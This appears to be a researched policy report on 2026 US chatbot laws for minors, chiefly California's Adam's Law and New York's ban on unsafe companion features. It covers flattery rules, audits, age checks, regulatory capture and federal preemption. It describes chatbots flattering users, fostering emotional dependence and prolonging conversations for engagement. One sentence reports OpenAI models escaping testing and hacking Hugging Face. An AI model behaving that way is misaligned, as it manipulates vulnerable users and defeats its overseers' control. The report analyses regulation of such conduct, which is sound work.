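The longer version of the section would have barred financial ties between auditor and operator and required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. Legislators left both requirements out of the version that now applies and relied on AB 1405 for rules about conflicts of interest. But AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors starts no later than January 1, 2029, the same day the first audits are due. An operator that finishes its audit in 2028 may be able to hire an auditor whom those rules don't yet bind.

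### What changed between June and September

Legislators made the rules about chatbot behaviour more detailed during the summer of 2026, but they weakened the means of checking them.

| Subject | June 2026 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-building | Measures against claims to be human or conscious | Also covers romantic interest, claims of a special relationship and encouraging emotional reliance |
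| Notifications | Off during specified hours | Off at all times by default |
| Flattery | Measures against validation that serves engagement and impairs the user's autonomy | Measures against excessive praise or flattery |
| Risk assessment | Yearly, using data from actual use | Before each new or substantially changed release, with no explicit duty to use such data |
| Audits | Yearly, under rules written by the attorney general | First by 2029, then every two years |
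| Access to findings | Full reports to the attorney general, data for researchers and a yearly public report | Summaries, with the full report available to the attorney general for cause |
| Punitive damages | Available | Not mentioned |

A later draft, summarised by CalMatters (2026), would also have required operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to minors. This general duty could have covered a harmful feature that the draft did not list. The final law dropped the duty, so operators know more clearly what to avoid, but a new way of holding children's attention may fall outside the rules.

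Some supporters of the bill had also questioned yearly audits, including the advocacy group Oakland Privacy, which recommended a two-year cycle. Two years is a long time between audits of a chatbot that changes every few months, though the extra audit before a riskier release partly makes up for this.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June draft defined sycophancy, or flattery, by its link to engagement and required measures only against validation likely to impair the user's autonomy. Business groups called this subjective and asked for a ban on specific conduct. A start-up association warned that it was too vague to follow and might violate the First Amendment.

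The enacted rule is easier to apply than the June draft because a parent can recognise excessive praise in a transcript without knowing anything about a company's reward signals. But a chatbot can be sycophantic without praising anyone. If a boy falls out with a friend, for example, a chatbot might tell him in a neutral tone that he was right and owes no apology. This kind of endorsement affected people's judgement in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The June draft might have covered that reply if the company's product tests showed that agreement kept children coming back, but the enacted rule covers it only if it can be called flattery.

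By removing the definition, legislators removed the direct link between flattery and the business model. Under the June draft, an auditor would have had good reason to ask whether the company trained on approval ratings or chose versions based on how many users returned. An auditor can still argue that a company whose reward signals encourage flattery hasn't taken reasonable measures against it. The company may reply that documents about its filters and test results are enough.

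### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York chose stricter bans with less checking. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on October 28, 2026 that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors or to anyone whose age they have not determined. The law covers any generative AI that converses in ordinary language and adapts its replies to the user. Its exceptions are narrow, so it appears to cover general-purpose chatbots.

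New York's list includes sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, emotional appeals and suggestions that the chatbot is human or has a relationship with the user. It also includes "flattery or sycophancy", while California's law requires the flattery to be excessive. A chatbot that simply agreed with a child's mistaken view could break New York's law but comply with California's.

New York also bars outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, even if the user asks for them. A chatbot could probably tell a student that an essay's second paragraph repeats the first, but it might break the law by writing "I think the ending is weak", even though a ban on flattery should encourage that kind of candour. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness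 ends and prohibited behavior begins".

New York's memory rule may interfere with a safeguard. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal affairs from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before. This would make it harder for the chatbot to simulate an old friend, but it could also rule out the summaries of earlier warning signs that OpenAI gives its model. Unlike California's rule, New York's has no exception for safety. The attorney general could try to clarify this point through regulations before operators remove a useful protection.

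One of the twelve features concerns engagement directly. Operators may not provide outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* calls this "vague and circular" and says companies can't tell optimising engagement from giving a helpful answer. The criticism is fair, and the rule also seems to depend on the guardrails a company already has, so it would restrict a company with weak guardrails less. A ban on prolonging a conversation after a child says goodbye would be clearer and apply equally to every company.

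Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, but it is unclear from the text whether each message, user or feature counts as one. If each message counted, 1,000 flattering replies could cost $25 million. The state can also ask a court to make a company give up profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data. The order can cover any algorithm trained on that data, and losing a model would worry a company more than most fines.

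New York requires no audits, risk assessments or time limits, so its officials will have to rely on complaints, their own tests and documents they obtain from companies. These may be enough to enforce a rule against chatbots claiming to be human, which anyone can test, but they are much less suited to enforcing the rule on engagement, which depends on what the company was optimising for.

LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare. New York requires them to offer more than one way to establish age, including one that doesn't need a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They can't just accept a user's claim to be an adult, whereas California lets them rely on an age bracket that a parent entered on a device. New York's method should catch more children who lie about their age, but it puts more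 adults through an age check.

### Which rules affect the money?

The measures in both states fall into three groups. Some limit what a chatbot can say, some limit designs that build a relationship or a habit, and others let outsiders hold the company to account.

| Measure | Kind | California | New York | Effect on the incentive to increase use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sexual or self-harm content | Content | Yes | Yes | Small, except for companies that sell sexual roleplay |
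| Crisis referrals | Content | Yes | Not in the 2026 law | Small |
| Limits on flattery and emotional appeals | Relationship | Yes | Yes, and broader | Removes some ways to win approval and return visits |
| Limits on memory | Relationship | Yes | Yes | Makes attachment less likely |
| Time limits and no notifications | Relationship | Yes | No | Caps hours of use and removes a way to bring users back |
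| Limits on targeted advertising | Relationship | Yes | No | Lowers what a child's attention is worth |
| Ban on purchases to maintain the relationship | Relationship | Yes | Not by name | Removes one source of income |
| Risk assessments and audits | Accountability | Yes | No | Indirect, if someone acts on the findings |
| Penalties | Accountability | Yes, plus private suits | Yes, including loss of profits | Makes violations less profitable |

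The rule on purchases affects revenue most directly. An app can still sell a child a new voice for a companion, but the companion is not allowed to tell the child that it will feel abandoned if they don't pay.

A daily time limit saves money for a subscription business with heavy users but reduces profit for a business that relies on advertising. The invented subscription from earlier costs $20 a month, and each reply costs the company one cent. A teenager who gets 60 replies an hour for four hours a day costs the company $72 over 30 days, and a two-hour limit would cut that to $36. If the company instead gives the service away and earns an average of 1.2 cents per reply from advertisements, its profit from the same teenager over 30 days is $14.40 without the limit and $7.20 with it.

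The two-hour limit also does little to reduce the number of people who come back each day. A company with a target for daily users, such as the one reported at OpenAI, could meet it even if every child stayed within the limit. The default ban on notifications affects that target more, because it removes an easy way to bring children back.

Neither California nor New York limits how much weight a developer may give to users' approval, or bars it from choosing between versions based on how many people return. In a 2025 letter to AI companies, 42 attorneys general addressed commercial incentives more directly. They urged the companies to separate decisions about model safety from "revenue optimization", and to judge executives and staff on safety as well as growth. They also asked companies to let outsiders test models before release and publish the results without needing the company's approval.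 The two states adopted none of these requests in their chatbot laws.

Rules about a company's internal decisions would be harder to write than a two-hour limit. They could also forbid useful work, since people return to good products as well as manipulative ones. A modest first step would be to make operators give auditors the results of their product tests, including those for rejected versions, and explain each choice. This would leave the decisions with operators but make it harder for them to hide a pattern of putting return visits ahead of users' interests.

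### How little protects adults

The strictest laws protect children, although most of the experiments on flattery and loneliness studied adults. Once a California operator has established that a user is at least 18, Adam's Law allows unlimited sessions, flattery, simulated romance and pleas to stay. SB 243 still requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial, where someone might be misled, and a crisis protocol. Adults whom a company misled or treated unfairly can also turn to general consumer-protection law, but such claims are hard to prove.

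Adults in California get some protection by accident when an operator doesn't check ages, because it must then treat everyone as a child. Few large companies are likely to do this, since it would limit paying adults to two hours a day until the operator knew they weren't children. In New York, adults lose the new protections as soon as they pass an age check. An older New York law still requires companion operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person.

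Lawmakers have a reason to treat adults differently, since many adults like a warm or flattering companion and a state that denied them one would be overriding their choice. Yet some rules would restrict adults very little. A rule against pleading with users who have just said goodbye would support a choice they had already made, and notifications could be off until an adult turned them on. Oakland Privacy asked California to extend the whole bill to all users, but legislators could have extended only the parts that help adults do what they say they want.

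### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could give children in every state the same protection. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further than California or New York by banning companion chatbots for minors. As introduced, it would require companies to verify users' ages and would create criminal penalties for knowingly offering chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Every chatbot would also have to tell users it is not human, both at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes after that.

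A ban is easier to enforce than a limit on flattery, but it would take companion chatbots away from teenagers who benefit from them, and it gives operators no reason to make their products safer for teenagers who get around the ban. For adults, the bill's main protection is disclosure, which did not make flattery less persuasive in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

### Rules in other countries

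The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

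A regulator can rely on a system's effect without proving what the company intended, but it would have to show that the technique materially distorted someone's behaviour and that significant harm was at least likely. A companion chatbot that drove a vulnerable user into debt might meet that standard, but keeping millions of people talking for an extra minute and a half every night would not.

The European Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act that could fill part of this gap. It would address manipulative interfaces and addictive design across consumer products, including features that are legal today because nobody can prove serious harm. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new duties for some time.

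China's internet regulator has addressed emotional dependence more directly. Draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025, would forbid providers to design services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave an emotional companion. These rules would cover adults too. An inspector would need to see a company's internal targets to establish a design goal, but could use an ordinary account to check whether the service obstructs users who try to leave.

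Australia's online safety codes concentrate on content. Since March 2026 they have required companion chatbot services to keep children away from sexual material and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Companies that ignore a direction to comply can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A chatbot that avoided those subjects could still encourage a child to keep talking by saying every evening that it had missed them.

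The UK government announced in February 2026 that it planned to extend the illegal-content duties of its Online Safety Act from some AI chatbots to all of them. This would make more companies responsible for what their chatbots produce. But the duties would not restrict flattering users or drawing out goodbyes, because neither is illegal content.

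## Can regulation itself fail or do harm?

Several of the AI laws passed in 2026 had support from companies they regulate. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois audit law and California's two laws on auditors, and OpenAI also endorsed Adam's Law. These laws may be sensible, or they may serve the companies better than the public. Company support raises concerns about *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies can make capture easier by shaping the law that gives the regulator its powers.

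### OpenAI and California's chatbot rules

In 2025 OpenAI argued that state AI laws would cause confusion and cost companies too much. Its president, Greg Brockman, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposed such laws (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). The company's lobbyists also opposed the children's chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed that October (KQED, *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*).

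OpenAI then prepared a ballot measure that would have let California's voters decide the rules. Common Sense Media, a sponsor of the vetoed bill, planned a rival measure. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's version mostly repeated existing law, while the rival also banned children from using certain AI systems. On January 9, 2026, the two organisations merged their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint measure, which would have required age checks and independent safety audits and prohibited advertising targeted at children.

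Two other child-safety groups warned lawmakers that the measure defined harm too narrowly to cover emotional distress caused by companion chatbots, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because it limited families' ability to sue. John Bennett, who runs one of the groups that wrote to lawmakers, added that if voters approved the measure, legislators could change it only by a two-thirds vote. In the 80-member Assembly, 27 members could then have blocked any improvement. Adam's Law later passed with far more than two thirds, so stronger rules would still have been possible, but a company would have needed fewer allies to block them.

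The sponsors halted the measure, and legislators built Adam's Law on its framework. Critics got part of what they wanted. Families can sue over serious emotional distress, although the required risk assessments still cover only "severe" psychological harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the negotiations, according to Forlini. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) reports that Altman also tried to speak to Newsom in the week before the bill passed. Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law's requirements because it doesn't allow users under 18, but any operator that bars children and checks ages can use the same exemption.

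Legislators weakened the bill's audit rules that summer. Forlini's source on the negotiations couldn't disclose which points were most contentious, so the public can't tell whether any company asked for that change.

### Telling capture from agreement

A company's support for a law is weak evidence of sincerity if the law costs it little. OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to users it believes are under 18, so those users bring in no advertising revenue on the free plan, but each reply still costs money. A two-hour daily limit might save OpenAI money. Fines of up to $15,000 per child and the loss of default notifications are more serious burdens. The Illinois audit would cost a large developer a tiny share of its revenue, and the developer picks the auditor.

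OpenAI's position on California's SB 53, a law on advanced models, is harder to interpret. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may have concluded that it had been wrong, or it may have hoped to head off harsher regulation, and the request would be the same either way.

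What companies ask for in private would be better evidence of whether they support regulation. If legislatures published every amendment a company proposed, anyone could check whether it praised audits in public while trying to weaken them in committee. Political spending is also informative, since a company whose executives fund opponents of the state laws it endorses has hedged its support. It would also help to know whether a company supports rules that hurt it more than its rivals, and whether it still supports them a year after a scandal.

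Other industries try to influence these laws too. California's society of accountants wanted its members to be exempt from the audit regulations in the June draft of SB 1119, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state's final law on AI auditors lets accountants meet most of its requirements by following their profession's standards. That may be reasonable, because a state board already disciplines accountants, but it also gives accounting firms an advantage in a new market.

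Excluding companies from the discussion would be a poor remedy for regulatory capture, because legislators need to know how the products work. OpenAI told them, for example, that most teenagers use ChatGPT for specific projects. Legislators could ask for the data behind such claims and let outside researchers examine it. If a state passed no law for fear of capture, the companies would write all the rules.

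### Costs for small companies

American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the yearly risk assessments and audits in the June draft would burden small companies disproportionately. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said that European audits were expensive and never-ending. The committee's account of these objections gives no cost estimate. The nearest available figure is Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit of a frontier developer. That would be 15% to 30% of revenue for a startup earning $2 million a year, but about 0.1% for a company earning $500 million. A child-safety audit of one chatbot might be cheaper, but the startup would still pay a much larger share of its revenue.

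High fixed compliance costs can protect large companies from competition, even if nobody intended that. Legislators responded with revenue thresholds, so operators earning less than $500 million need no child-safety audit until 2032. This threshold seems unlikely to discourage companies from growing past it, since crossing it would cost a company perhaps 0.1% of its revenue.

The bigger problem is that a company's revenue shows whether it can afford an audit, but not how dangerous its product is. A romantic companion app with $20 million in revenue and two million teenage users would stay exempt from audits for years. A threshold based on the number of children who use a product would cover it. The state could first require a narrow test, such as checking crisis referrals in a few hundred conversations, which costs far less than examining how a company trains its models. This would not resolve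 the startups' complaint about risk assessments, because any operator that admits children has to do one before each major release, whatever its revenue.

### Age checks and monitoring

To protect children, a company has to find out which users are children, which means learning something about adults too. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million adult users and 10 million minors, and estimates their ages from how they write. If it mistakes 5% of adults for minors, 5 million people must prove their age with an ID or a photograph of their face, or accept a child's limits. If it also misses 10% of minors, a million children get the adult version. The company can make the check stricter to catch more children, but then it will mistake more adults for minors.

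California's method requires less information, because developers must rely mainly on the age bracket that a parent entered on the device. Other proposals may require more. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating a deal in which Congress would override state AI laws and pass a federal age verification law, and that free-speech groups objected.

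Crisis safeguards require a company to analyse what users write, and mistakes matter more when the company then alerts someone else. The June draft of SB 1119 would have given companies 12 hours to alert any parent with a linked account if a child faced a "substantial risk" of harm. Suppose 1,500 of a million teenage users show signs of a crisis in a given week. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would send about 1,200 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. Some alerts would reveal a teenager's secret to a parent who is part of the problem, and teenagers who expect an alert may stop confiding in anyone.

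The enacted law is more carefully written. It applies to credible and imminent threats of suicide or self-harm and lets the operator connect the child to a crisis line instead of telling a parent.

Failing to report a threat can also be disastrous. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not told the Canadian police. It later found that the attacker had opened a second account. Nobody knows whether a warning would have prevented the killings. A law that required companies to report threats would also send police many reports about people who were writing fiction or venting anger, so it would need to define when a threat is serious enough to report.

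Deleting conversations protects privacy but destroys evidence. The June draft would have required operators to delete a child's chats within 48 hours by default. A family that discovered a problem a week later might have found no record of it, and an auditor would have had fewer real conversations to examine. One compromise is to keep encrypted records that staff can open only after an alert, a court order or a parent's request.

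### Limits on speech

The American Innovators Network warned that a vague ban on sycophancy would invite censorship and might violate the First Amendment. A company that can't tell which compliments are illegal may suppress harmless ones. The enacted ban on excessive flattery is clearer, but it still restricts speech.

No authoritative ruling has settled whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's words, and Garcia's case ended before an appeals court could consider the question. The Assembly committee's staff agree with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that the government may stop an AI "operating on its own". But Sunstein also accepts that restricting an AI can violate people's rights, which could include the rights of users who want to read a chatbot's replies.

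Volokh and other legal scholars, whom the committee also cites, suggest that AI output may carry people's message when they carefully craft it to reflect their views. By that reasoning, a developer that wrote detailed instructions about its chatbot's opinions would have a stronger claim to protection than one that trained its chatbot mainly on users' ratings. New York's ban on presenting outputs as a chatbot's personal opinions could therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge, especially if a company chose the opinions.

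A 2025 ruling gives some idea of how courts might treat other parts of these laws. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with large amounts of sexual material. States may keep such material from children, but most of what a general chatbot writes is legal for a child to read, so the ruling may not justify an age check for someone who wants help with algebra.

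In NetChoice v. Bonta, a federal appeals court mostly refused to block California's restrictions on personalised social media feeds for minors, but it did block a rule on displaying like counts because that rule singled out particular content. Time limits and default notification settings apply whatever a chatbot writes, so they look legally safer than lists of forbidden statements. A legislature could reduce this risk by restricting design first and reserving bans on statements for serious harms, such as encouraging suicide.

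### What users could lose

Companion chatbots can temporarily relieve loneliness, and a ban would take that relief away from people who have nobody else. The Assembly committee cites figures suggesting that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 24% of them at least weekly and 11% daily. Most would seldom reach a two-hour limit. Those who reach it may include the children most at risk of dependence and those who rely on a chatbot while ill or grieving.

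Adam's Law could still lead, one company at a time, to something like the total ban for minors that Newsom feared in 2025, because it exempts operators from most of its requirements if they bar children. A company that earns little from teenagers may decide that excluding them is cheaper than protecting them. If the safest companies did so first, children would be left with less safe products.

Some users will also switch to a product with fewer safeguards. In tests by Cantor and colleagues, models directly answered the riskiest suicide questions 4.6% of the time in companies' own apps and 24.8% of the time without the apps' protections. Suppose a time limit stops teenagers from asking some of these questions in a protected app. If they ask more than about 19% of those blocked questions (4.6 ÷ 24.8) in a product with the 24.8% rate instead, the limit leads to more dangerous answers. Nobody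 has measured how many questions would move.

Models that run on a user's own device are the hardest to regulate. A teenager with a good laptop can download a free model and use it without an age check, a time limit or a company that could notice a crisis. Regulators could still regulate app stores and the websites that distribute models, but they couldn't recall copies that people already have. Some rules would still work, since few people would leave a chatbot because it stopped pleading with them at the end of a conversation. But a teenager locked out halfway through a conversation has a good reason to look for another chatbot. Regulators could reduce the damage by letting a child in distress finish a conversation, and by checking where users go after a limit takes effect.

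### Weak agencies and false comfort

An agency needs people who can tell a good test from a bad one, and AI companies can usually pay them more. New York City's agency missed most of the problems in the hiring audits it reviewed. California's Government Operations Agency must soon judge whether auditors of advanced AI are competent, which is harder than reviewing hiring audits.

Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, argues that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and favours a competitive market of independent verifiers that the government can rely on, according to *What They're Saying*, the Office of Lori Trahan's collection of praise for a federal bill. Private firms can hire faster than an agency can, and outsourcing to them reduces the number of experts the government needs. But the government still needs some experts to notice when a verifier is careless.

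Legislators make mistakes as well. TechNet complained that the June draft of Adam's Law overlapped with SB 243's rules for minors. Legislators removed much of the overlap by deleting the older rules, which apparently caused the six-month gap in break reminders. TechNet also objected that California was adding a second set of rules before anyone knew whether SB 243 worked, since companies don't have to send their first reports until July 2027. That is a fair point about the lack of evidence, but waiting would have left children with a weaker law for at least another year.

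A poor audit can be worse than none if people trust it. Suppose that 20 of 100 chatbots have weak crisis safeguards, and an audit passes all 80 good ones but also 12 of the weak ones. A parent who picks a chatbot that passed has a 13% chance of getting a weak one, compared with 20% without the audit. But if parents supervise less because the chatbot passed, and this makes a weak chatbot twice as dangerous, their children are worse off on average. If the audit had passed only two of the weak ones, the chance would be about 2%, and children would be safer than with no audit, even with less supervision.

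A pass can also help a company in court. Under California's SB 813, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. An injured family can still argue that the auditor tested only short conversations, but only if it can see what the auditor did. Publishing each audit's scope, the number and length of its test conversations, and the records the company refused to provide would make a pass from a superficial audit much less useful as a legal defence. Parents could also use this information to judge how much the certificate means.

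### One national standard or many state laws

Sixteen states had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July 2026, and companies say that following so many laws wastes money. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditing laws because they would add separate state rules while national and international standards were still being developed, according to Xinhua. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argues that a national law would give developers "clear rules of the road", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Chatbots can also harm children in states without chatbot laws, and those children deserve as much protection as children in California.

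The laws differ more often than they contradict each other. New York bans flattery of minors and California bans only excessive flattery, so a chatbot that satisfies New York's rule should satisfy California's. New York also bars some uses of memory that California permits. A company can often build one product that meets the strictest standard, but then one state's mistake affects users everywhere. If New York's memory rule forces a company to remove a useful suicide safeguard there, the company might remove it in all fifty states to save money.

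State laws also differ, which lets people compare their effects. Illinois will require an audit, California will impose a time limit, and New York will ban a broad list of features. New York's chatbot law takes effect six months before most of California's, so researchers could compare crisis referrals and teenagers' wellbeing in the two states before and after each date. Other things will change at the same time, and the comparison will be of little use unless someone starts collecting data before the laws take effect. A single national law would make this comparison impossible, though it could do more good if it were well written.

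### Where federal preemption stands

*Preemption* occurs when the law of a higher level of government overrides state or local law. By late November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had come from the executive branch, and none was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Date | Step | Effect on state laws |
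|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Creates a federal task force to sue over state AI laws, and denies some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones |
| March 20, 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 4, 2026 | House discussion draft | Would preempt state laws for three years |
| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement | Argues that existing federal rules already override some state laws where they conflict |
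| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would stop states from imposing certain new duties on developers |
| November 19, 2026 | Outline from Rep. Lori Trahan | Would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one |

A president can order federal lawyers to challenge a state law but can't cancel it by decree. EPIC has made this argument against each executive step, and says that the Federal Trade Commission also lacks the authority to preempt state laws. Courts have had little chance to rule on these arguments. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but in May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notices. The suits may have encouraged the change. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that June that other states were still passing AI laws.

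State laws that protect children seem less likely to be preempted than state laws that require audits. Under the executive order, the administration's proposal to Congress would not preempt state child-safety protections, according to EducationCounsel (2025). The FRONTIER Act would also leave in place protections for minors and rules for companies that deploy AI, so Adam's Law and New York's chatbot law would probably survive.

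The Illinois audit is more exposed to federal preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They narrowed its preemption before introducing part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would preempt laws already in force. In exchange, the largest developers would face federal audits and have to report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce.

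Trahan's November outline instead proposes what she calls "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and states could go beyond it. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the proposal's chances there, but the Senate and the president would also have to agree. If it passed, someone would have to decide whether a state's law was more protective than the federal one. A state might require fewer audits than Congress but let injured people sue, and companies and families would rank those two laws differently.

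The timing of a federal law could matter as much as its wording. AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Illinois's audit requirement is due to begin in 2028. If Congress overrode it in 2027 and the new federal office needed two years to organise its own audits, no US law would require an audit of a frontier developer in 2028.
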